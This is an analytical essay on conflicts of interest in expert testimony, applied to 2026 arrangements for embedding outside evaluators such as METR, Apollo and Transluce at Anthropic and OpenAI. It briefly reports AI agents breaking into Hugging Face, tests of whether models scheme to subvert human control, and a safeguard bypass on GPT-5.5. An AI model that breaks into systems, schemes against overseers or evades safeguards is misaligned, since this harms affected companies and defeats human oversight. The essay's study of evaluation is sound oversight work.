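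Casini and Landes use an estimate from earlier surveys that a conflict of interest makes favourable results between 1.3 and 4 times as likely overall. If the true figure is 4, a favourable result from a conflicted trial can be stronger evidence than one from an unconflicted trial only if unconflicted trials detect fewer than a quarter of the drugs that work, because no trial can detect more than 100% of them. If the figure is 1.3, the threshold rises to about 77%, and it is quite believable that unconflicted trials fall below that if they are small.

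A defender of the argument can reply that such conflicts aren't serious. Elliott separates riskier conditions from safer ones, and the defender might follow this approach by counting a conflict as serious when the client picks the expert and can easily replace her, the work leaves a lot to her discretion, and nobody checks it. The second premise is hard to deny for conflicts like that, but it looks false when the fee is small and the test has a fixed pass mark.

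The third premise is true for some readers and false for others, depending on what institutions do. If the tests are secret, the feared disaster is rare and only one evaluator has had access to the system, a reader may find nothing that makes up for the evaluator's lack of independence. If the company then publishes every transcript and several teams rescore them, the reader has something that makes up for it, although the evaluator hasn't changed.

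Casini and Landes would object to the conclusion as well. They accept the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which requires us to take account of all the evidence we have, including evidence about how far to trust the rest. Discarding a conflicted report violates this principle. But a moderate defender of the condition view can let the reader use the report to lower the probability of danger from 10% to 6.4%, and deny only that he is now justified in believing that the system is safe. Readers of research seem to do something similar. Barrios and colleagues estimate that a paper with a conflict of interest is worth 61% as much to them as one without, though this doesn't show that 61% is the right figure.

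### Four cases

Suppose the company's own engineer reports that its system is dangerous and loses her bonus by doing so. The reader has no reason to think that the bonus produced this verdict. If half of all systems were dangerous, a warning from the conflicted evaluator in the earlier example would raise the probability of danger to 93%. An admission against interest therefore refutes the claim that justified belief always requires an independent evaluator. Defenders of the independence condition can still limit it to verdicts the interested party would welcome.

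Now suppose the engineer finds the system safe and publishes every prompt and answer. A biologist who rescores the answers and gets the same result is justified in believing the engineer's verdict on them, despite the bonus. This case also refutes the claim that justified belief always requires independence. It doesn't refute the numbered argument, which is about readers who can't check the evidence.

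The legislator has to rely on other people to check, but those people don't have to be disinterested. A rival developer would be glad to find a mistake, and might look harder than a university would. So the legislator may need only a competent checker who doesn't share the company's interest. Rivals won't always meet that condition, because all the developers may want the public to believe that systems of this kind are safe.

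An independent assessor can be useless. A charity might pay a reviewer who has never tested an AI system, or the company might show her only its own summary. If she would clear a dangerous system as readily as a safe one, her clearance leaves the probability of danger at 10%, and the reader would learn more from the conflicted evaluator. This is consistent with the condition view, which holds that independence is necessary but not sufficient. The reader also needs to know whether the assessor can tell a dangerous system from a safe one.

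In the last case, the evaluator secretly owns shares in the company. The reader looked for a conflict of interest, found a signed declaration that she had none, and had no reason to doubt it. If justified belief requires the evaluator to actually be independent, the reader isn't justified in believing her. An evidentialist will find that implausible, because the reader has done everything his evidence required. A simple reliabilist might accept that conclusion, if evaluators with hidden shares are unreliable enough.

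A defender could say instead that the reader needs good reason to think the evaluator is independent. He has such reason, so his belief is justified. But it would be justified whether or not she was independent, so her independence is no longer a condition of justification.

These cases don't rule out a narrower condition. It applies to a reader who can't check the evidence and who knows, or ought to know, that the expert has a serious conflict of interest. Such a reader isn't justified in believing a verdict that suits the interested party unless someone without that interest would probably have exposed any mistake in it.

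### If everybody has interests

Supporters of the safeguard view can argue that making independence a strict condition of justified belief leads to scepticism about experts. An evaluator paid by a charity may want its next grant, and the charity may raise more money when systems look dangerous. Government scientists want promotion. *Coping with the Conflict-of-Interest Pandemic by Listening to and Doubting Everyone* proposes that we generally assume a conflict of interest, whoever paid for the work and whatever the authors declare, and that researchers assume one in their own work too. If everyone has a conflict and justified belief requires independence, nobody is justified in believing any expert.

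Requiring the reader to establish an evaluator's independence also leads to a regress. To find out whether the evaluator is independent, the reader consults her declaration or a public register. Somebody compiled the register, and the reader then has to know whether that person is independent, and so on. At some point the reader has to take someone's word without having established their independence.

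Even a condition that ruled out only commercially funded research would exclude a lot of evidence. Casini and Landes cite a count in which almost 70% of the randomised trials in meta-analyses had a conflict of interest. In *It Takes a Village to Trust Science*, Contessa (2021) cites estimates that business accounts for about 60% of research and development spending in most countries.

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, reply to the claim that everyone has a conflict of interest. They think that treating interests in general as conflicts confuses the issue, and they point to substantial evidence that commercial sponsorship biases research. Everyone has interests, but an evaluator whose next contract is controlled by the developer has an unusual one. It favours one verdict on one system, may be worth most of her income, and could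 be removed by having somebody else pay her.

A shared interest also distorts a group's average judgement more than a mixture of different interests does. If ten evaluators each misjudge a system's danger by ten points, their average will typically be off by about three points when the directions of their errors are unrelated, but by the full ten when the same company pays them all and they all err in its favour.

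This reply rebuts the claim that all interests are alike, but only part of it supports the condition view. A specific and large interest is a reason to believe the expert less. If the interest can also be removed, an institution has a reason to remove it, but we have no further reason to doubt the expert, because an evaluator whose bias nobody could remove would be just as unreliable as one who would lose their bias if someone else paid them.

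The regress is easier to stop. Nobody can establish the reliability of every source before trusting any of them, so under a sensible condition the reader could accept the register until he has a reason to doubt it. An ordinary declaration of independence will usually satisfy that condition, which makes it much weaker.

The other main argument for the safeguard view is that rules have to cover cases that nobody can judge individually. A regulator which oversees hundreds of evaluations can't find out how each evaluator would respond to the prospect of each contract. But it can forbid developers to choose their evaluators, just as a legal alcohol limit applies even to drivers who could have got home safely. Guerrero explains that such a rule can help an institution get more of its decisions right by changing whose beliefs count, even if nobody's beliefs change. So a regulator could be right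 to ignore a verdict that a particular reader was justified in believing.

### Independence and expertise

A rule that excludes interested experts may exclude the people who know most. Guerrero describes several ways in which knowledge and interests come together. Sometimes the interest comes first, as with a campaigner who taught herself gun policy after an assassination attempt paralysed her husband. In other cases, one experience produces both. Guerrero imagines a man who grew up among gangs and drug dealing in Philadelphia, spent 12 years in prison, trained as a social worker and now campaigns for prison reform. His experience taught him things about addiction and prison that few academics know, and it also made him care about them, so an institution couldn't have his knowledge without his interest.

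Money is different, because an engineer's salary doesn't make her an expert. But her job may, since helping to build a system can teach her things that outsiders can't learn from a few weeks of testing. If she leaves the company, she keeps that knowledge after the salary stops, at least until a new version makes it out of date.

The earlier error rates give a rough idea of how much expertise is worth giving up for independence. The conflicted evaluator catches 40% of dangerous systems and clears 97% of safe ones. An independent evaluator who clears 90% of safe systems must catch more than about 44% of dangerous ones for her clearance to be better evidence of safety. If lack of access or experience keeps her below that, a regulator who can consult only one of them would do better with the conflicted evaluator.

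In medicine, regulators often can't avoid conflicted evidence. Casini and Landes note that drug companies typically sponsor the large late-stage trials on which approval depends, and that large unconflicted trials are often unavailable. A regulator can still let the company supply the evidence and leave the verdict to people the company doesn't pay. This keeps much of the expertise, but the verdict will only be as good as the evidence the company chooses to produce.

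### What is wrong with biased research?

In *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias?*, Reutlinger (2020) argues for an "evidential account", on which researchers whose work is distorted by a sponsor's interests go wrong by making false claims about how strongly their data support a hypothesis.

One of his examples is bisphenol A, a chemical in the plastics used for food and drink cans. In a 2005 survey, vom Saal and Hughes found that 90% of publicly funded studies of low doses reported significant effects, while no industry-funded study did. Industry-funded researchers had used a strain of rat that barely responds to chemicals of this kind. In two of their studies, they checked the rats' sensitivity by giving some of them DES, a hormone that scientists already knew could cause cancer, and those rats didn't react either. The published articles didn't mention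 that DES had served as a check, and later industry-funded studies left the check out.

Nobody had to falsify a result, because rats that wouldn't react to a carcinogen will show no effect of bisphenol A whether or not it is harmful. The experiments therefore gave almost no support to the claim that low doses are safe. Reutlinger draws here on the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, who holds that a hypothesis gains support only from passing a test that would very probably have exposed it if it were false. A reader should ask a similar question about an evaluator, which is whether they would very probably have rejected the claim if it were false.

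On this account, money is a cause of the mistake, not the mistake itself. Some publicly funded laboratories first used the same rats, then switched to more sensitive animals. If one of them had concluded that bisphenol A was safe, it would have made the same false claim about the evidence without any conflict of interest. An industry scientist who described her results accurately would not have made that mistake. These cases fit the evidence view better than the condition view, because a conflict of interest doesn't determine whether the work is sound.

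*If the Facts Were Not Untruths, Their Implications Were* raises the difficulty that a sponsored claim can mislead people without being false. Reutlinger discusses one of its examples, an article on the antidepressant Paxil that called the drug "generally well tolerated" in adolescents. Eleven of the 93 patients who took it had serious adverse effects, compared with two of those who took a placebo. The phrase is true if it means that most patients had no serious adverse effects. Reutlinger answers that readers of a medical article would naturally take it to mean much more, and the data don't support that reading.

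He seems right about Paxil. But his answer wouldn't cover an evaluator who wrote only that 400 prompts had failed to produce dangerous instructions, and left readers to conclude that the system was safe. She wouldn't have misstated the strength of her evidence, because she wouldn't have said how strong it was.

The evidential account is also of limited use to lay readers, because applying it requires knowing whether the data support the verdict, and they consulted an expert because they couldn't tell. The funding of the bisphenol A studies was a clue that someone should examine the rats used in them. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Leefmann (2021) concludes that neither evidential nor social accounts of science fully explain what is wrong with sponsorship bias, but prefers the social ones.

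### The institution as part of the process

So far we have considered a reader deciding whether to trust one evaluator, but Wilholt argues that trust in scientific results is always partly trust in groups. One article on a detector at the Large Hadron Collider lists 2,926 authors, and no reader could assess them one by one. Even assessing every author wouldn't tell a reader whether to trust the group, because its reliability also depends on how its members share information and criticise one another. For example, honest people can produce a misleading report if nobody passes on the bad results.

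If a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it, the institution around the evaluator is part of that process. Suppose the conflicted evaluator works in two countries, and in one of them a regulator repeats her tests and overturns half of her false clearances without overturning any correct ones. When a clearance survives this check, the probability of danger is 3.3%. In the other country nobody checks, and the probability is 6.4%. Her conflict and her work are the same in both countries, but a reader in the first has better grounds for believing a clearance.

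This approach may leave much less to argue about. Independence is a safeguard because an institution adopts it to prevent errors. It also contributes to justification because it helps make the process reliable. But no particular evaluator has to be independent if the rest of the process catches her mistakes.

Contessa describes a similar view of science, on which peer review and replication can make a community trustworthy even though its members want fame and money. He thinks this view is too flattering to science as it is. Scientific communities have agreed on falsehoods out of shared prejudice, as nineteenth-century anthropologists did about race and intelligence. Following the philosopher James Robert Brown, he adds that private money biases the results of medical research and steers researchers towards new drugs they can patent and away from old drugs or changes in diet. Checking published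 studies doesn't reveal what research was neglected as a result.

In *Epistemic Trust in Science*, Wilholt (2013) gives another reason to look at whole communities. The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on values, and research communities settle it partly by convention, for example by treating 5% as the highest reasonable significance level. Trusting a result therefore involves trusting the community to have set suitable standards. Wilholt concludes that trusting an informant ideally includes relying on her to have the right attitude to the possible consequences of her work.

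An interested party could influence these standards as well. Sheldon Sommers, a scientist paid by the tobacco industry, said in court that a cause had to be both necessary and sufficient for its effect. By that definition, smoking wouldn't count as a cause of lung cancer, since some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. Reutlinger imagines a field that adopted this definition as a convention. Its researchers would be wrong about the evidence without breaking any rule of their field.

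So the question of independence also applies to the institution. If developers funded the regulator and wrote the tests, repeating those tests wouldn't catch the dangers that the tests were bad at detecting. Someone who holds that independence is a condition of justified belief can concede that the evaluator needn't be independent but insist that some part of the process must be.

### Does the reader have to know about the safeguards?

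On the simplest reliabilist theory, the safeguards only need to exist and work, so a reader who has never heard of the regulator's repeat tests can be justified because of them. Oddly, if he moves to the country where nobody checks, he may no longer be justified, even though he reads the same kind of report, believes it for the same reasons and couldn't notice the difference.

Leefmann and Lesle reject reliabilism as an account of what lay people learn from experts. They want a justification that the lay person can assess himself, because he may have to defend his belief to others. Often "a reliable expert told me so" is enough, but a more critical audience will want further reasons. A legislator who votes to allow a release can expect such an audience, and safeguards that work well won't help him answer it if he has never heard of them.

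Whether safeguards are enough to justify a reader's belief in an evaluator's report may depend on whether he knows about her conflict of interest. If he doesn't, and had no reason to look for one, he has no specific reason to doubt the report, and the existence of safeguards may be enough. Once he learns that the company paid her, he has such a reason. A safeguard he doesn't know about can't remove it, although the safeguard still makes the report more likely to be true.

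Someone can know that a safeguard exists without knowing whether it works. A reader who knew Gujarat's rules for auditors, but not how often their reports were false, would have trusted the audits more than they deserved.

Contessa warns against expecting citizens to investigate all this themselves, since few have the time or the training. He would put more of the effort into improving the institutions through which scientific knowledge reaches people. Citizens could then rely on journalists or campaigners to warn them if the safeguards failed, provided citizens had some reason to think these groups would find out.

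### What each view still has to explain

A defender of the restricted condition has to say when a conflict becomes serious. The size of a fee and the length of a relationship vary by degrees, so any line she draws will separate two evaluators who are almost equally reliable. She could avoid this by requiring that the verdict, rather than the evaluator, be independent. Reutlinger, in *Objectivity as Independence*, defines scientific objectivity in terms of counterfactual independence. By that definition, a verdict would be independent if it would have been the same whoever had paid. But readers can't observe what an evaluator would have said under another contract. They would have to treat the evaluator's actual contract as evidence about that, which is what the evidence view recommends.

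Someone who holds the evidence view has to explain what a reader should do when he doesn't know how much weight to give a conflict of interest. Telling him to believe the report somewhat less is little help if he can't say whether the probability of danger is then 2% or 10%. It is also unclear how low that probability has to be before he may simply believe that the system is safe.

Supporters of the safeguard view need to say what a reader should conclude when an institution breaks its own independence rule. If the rule exists because conflicts of interest lead to errors, the breach looks like a reason to doubt the institution's verdict, so independence matters to belief as well as to policy. If the rule exists only to keep the public's trust, they have to explain why it should make the public trust verdicts more.

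Those who judge a belief by the whole process that produced it have to say which process they mean. The same report might be at once the product of a national evaluation system that is usually right, a developer whose reports are often wrong, and an evaluator who has never done this kind of test before.

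## How independent are those who evaluate AI systems before release?

The factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Developers of advanced AI systems also choose their evaluators. Some of the best-known evaluators take no money from developers, but developers can refuse them any access to the system, a power the factories did not have over their auditors.

The arrangements for evaluating AI systems changed quickly in 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, proposed that developers take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its terms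 on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November.

### Who pays

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit, funded mainly by donations, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It also doesn't accept compensation for its work with developers, according to its *Featured Research*.

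Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have let METR use their AI models heavily for free. METR uses the models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so if a developer withdrew this support, METR's research and engineering would become more expensive. But several developers provide it, so METR depends less on any one of them than an evaluator that gets most of its income from a single contract.

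Transluce, another non-profit, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its work there, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks.

Apollo Research, which looks for signs that AI models scheme against their developers, has worked with OpenAI before. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint studies, including a stress test of OpenAI's training against scheming. That experience should make Apollo better at detecting scheming. It also gives Apollo an interest that could bias its judgement, because a new finding might show that the joint studies missed something. Davis counts a person's earlier statements among the things that can bias them.

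Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessor's. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire has shown that it can refuse OpenAI's money, but its owners also know what OpenAI might pay for the company.

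Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has other business with Anthropic, which a harsh verdict from Faculty could put at risk even if Faculty charged nothing for its evaluations. A funding disclosure in the report might not reveal this.

### Public money and public interests

A government-funded evaluator doesn't need a developer's money, but may still need its cooperation. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. OpenAI was entitled to release the model anyway,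 and did. The institute's financial and organisational independence gave it no control over its access to the model.

Governments have interests as well. The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name. The institute belonged to NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as a way to "advance safe and trustworthy AI innovation". The department's work includes promoting American industry, so it may not welcome a finding that a leading American product is too dangerous to sell. An official who reports such a finding doesn't risk losing a client, but her minister may have promised voters that AI will bring growth.

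The two kinds of money also mix. METR's donors include the UK institute, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, which helps to regulate developers. METR therefore advises a regulator on companies whose permission it needs for much of its work. This might make METR too lenient, because it wants to keep its access, or too strict, because alarming findings make a regulator want more advice. Nobody has measured either effect.

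### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
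2. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these in public.
3. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, though it can still remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, but it can't reveal the information itself.

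Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An employee may then mention a document that an outsider wouldn't have known to ask for.

The exclusion of model architecture is harder to judge. The protection of trade secrets adequately explains it, since a model's design is among a developer's most valuable assets. But Reuters reported, in the same article carried by CNA, that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a change in design might make a model's reasoning harder to read. METR could perhaps detect such a change from the model's behaviour, but examining the design directly would be easier.

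Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that this comparison works against Anthropic. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice, and he thinks six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with what they are given. It seems more important that Anthropic chose to invite METR and can stop inviting them because the arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss inspectors if it dislikes what they write.

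### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They differ from one another and are mostly narrower than Anthropic's agreement with METR.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years. They will examine four claims: that training doesn't give models an incentive to subvert human control, that strong tests don't bring out attempts to do so, that no such attempts have occurred while OpenAI used the models internally, and that the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, but only for the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold anything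 merely because it would look bad.

Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI only uses internally, along with the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Checking evaluators for conflicts of interest is sensible, but the company being evaluated has an obvious conflict of its own.

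METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader project, a wide survey of misaligned behaviour. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, will go ahead only if the two organisations agree on what it will cover.

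| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | Only with staff OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI provides for context |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with nothing on internal-only models |
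| What the developer can redact | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator discuss redactions publicly? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The restriction on internal-only models is serious because a developer's newest model is often internal-only for a while, and this is when an early warning about risks would be most useful. Transluce can still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone who isn't an OpenAI executive will read them. But the public will have to rely on that committee to act, without knowing what it has read.

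Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If the records don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits its conclusions. This is better than silence because readers know that something is missing, but they can't tell whether it is a switched-off monitor or a trivial mistake that OpenAI didn't want to discuss.

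### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Von Arx asks people to imagine being an employee who may only discuss company information with approved coworkers.

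That last rule probably damages independence the most. Evaluators most need to hear from employees who believe their managers are hiding a problem, but those employees are unlikely to come forward if their managers will find out first. thezvi reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't claim to know whether the firings were justified. Even if they were, other employees may have concluded that talking to evaluators is dangerous.

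All three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's commitment and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They know the company well, but they have just lost their jobs there and may have a grievance. The published terms support much of what they say, so readers don't have to rely on their word.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar objections and adds that OpenAI has set different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. Readers can check most of the claims against the evaluators' own announcements, so the lawsuit is a much stronger reason to be careful with the article's tone and choice of facts than to doubt the facts.

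OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work there, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. In its account of its protocols, OpenAI gives security and confidentiality as reasons for the limits. Both concerns are real, because a stolen model could do a great deal of harm, and an evaluator who works for several developers could carry one company's secrets to another without meaning to.

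Such reasons explain why OpenAI screens visitors and keeps them on site. They are a much weaker justification for stopping a cleared evaluator, who is already on site and bound to secrecy, from talking privately with an employee she chooses. Anthropic also has trade secrets, and it allows METR much more.

Despite the criticism, thezvi thinks people should be happy that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations. His main complaint about the content is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the access limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

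### Who has the last word on publication?

As recently as June, METR had much weaker publication rights. In a "note on independence" at the start of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Readers never see posts that a company refuses to approve, but here they at least knew about the condition and could allow for it.

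Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant power over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried that the findings might reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Developers can also influence when evaluators publish their findings. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which is that developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give companies such time, since publishing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. But the same delay means that the public could use a system for weeks without knowing of a danger that its developer and evaluator know about. The length of the delay therefore matters a great deal, as does whether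 it covers findings that nobody could exploit, such as a company's failure to follow its own rules.

A developer can also leave evidence out of its own report before an evaluator comments on it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that included a section on AI systems that carry out AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that the company summarised without publishing, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out. A reader who saw only that there were no redactions to discuss could easily have thought that the report disclosed all its evidence.

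### What the evaluators ask for

On 18 September, six days after Altman made his promise, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on how developers should embed evaluators, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out five conditions:

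1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and evaluators shouldn't accept any payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
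4. Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for instance by suing them, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

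Neither company meets all of these conditions. Anthropic comes closer on access and publication, at least for METR, although it keeps the model architecture secret and its first-tier evaluators need permission to publish. OpenAI does better on the second condition, because it has given this level of access to four organisations and Anthropic has given it to only one. OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information" is much broader than the letter allows, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Faculty has difficulty meeting the first condition because Accenture has other business with Anthropic.

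The first condition also leaves a gap, because it forbids payment that depends on the findings but allows a flat fee from a developer that decides who gets the next contract. The fourth condition, secure funding, partly closes this gap, although the signatories don't say who would provide the money.

Some signatories work for the organisations that developers would embed. They include Transluce's chief executive, a member of METR's policy staff and a senior engineer at SecureBio. They know what the work requires, and they would also benefit if every developer had to embed evaluators. This interest might lead them to overlook weaknesses in evaluators, but it is unlikely to make their conditions too lenient towards developers.

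### AEF-1 and its critic

The Forum also has a written standard, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. It sets minimum conditions for calling a third-party evaluation independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Section 2.2 requires that the developer has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The standard therefore relies mainly on disclosure to address conflicts that fall short of control.

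The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks this is far from enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces ties between developers, charities and the Forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. The head of one member organisation, for example, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a charity that funds work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about these ties if the companies were BP and Shell and the charities had names like "Carboniferous Giving".

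After Bak-Coleman published his first post, people involved in the Forum pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. He responded with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), in which he looks for loopholes in the standard.

The checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman describes two real cases. One person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention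 his earlier job.

The wording of the question supports Bak-Coleman here. But the general requirement in section 2.4 is broader than the checklist, and a job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly a potential conflict of interest. METR seems to have treated it as one, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report. Readers who looked only at the checklist, and not at that section, would have got the wrong impression.

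METR also goes further than the checklist in its own policy. It tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest. This test would catch most of the cases on Bak-Coleman's list if people applied it well. But METR applies it to itself, and people tend to underestimate how far their own interests affect them. A question about a fixed period, such as "Have you worked for the developer in the last four years?", leaves less room for that misjudgement.

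Section 2.2 of the standard forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't forbid a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. The standard would require only that Goodfire disclose the stake, if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman adds that there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two American heart associations are stricter about such ties when they write medical guidelines. They let a panel member with a tie to a competing company join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

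A rival's stake in an evaluator creates a conflict of interest that could bias the verdict in either direction. Anthropic might gain if Goodfire embarrassed OpenAI, but it might also lose if a scandal turned the public against all AI companies. The open letter deals with this better than AEF-1 does because it bars any leading AI company from owning or controlling an evaluator, though it might still allow a minority investment.

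**Family and donors.** No specific question on the checklist covers an evaluator who gave his shares to his sister. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR refuses money from employees of the leading developers, but a donor can own shares in a company without working there. METR publishes the names of many of its donors, so outsiders can look into their holdings, though few readers will.

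It isn't obvious how such a stake would affect a verdict. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer good news about it. But people who fund research on catastrophic AI risks presumably worry about those risks, and some may be more inclined to support an organisation that finds them. The influence is also indirect, since donors don't commission particular reports and have no say over who writes them. The comparison with oil companies therefore seems exaggerated. It fits a charity that takes a company's money better than one that takes money from people who may hold the company's shares.

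Bak-Coleman's last and strongest objection is that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's worry that the developer may not invite her back if her report is unfavourable. Nearly all evaluators depend on developers for access, so disclosing this doesn't help readers tell them apart. Refusing payment doesn't help either, because METR can turn down a developer's money and still need its permission to do the work that METR's donors fund.

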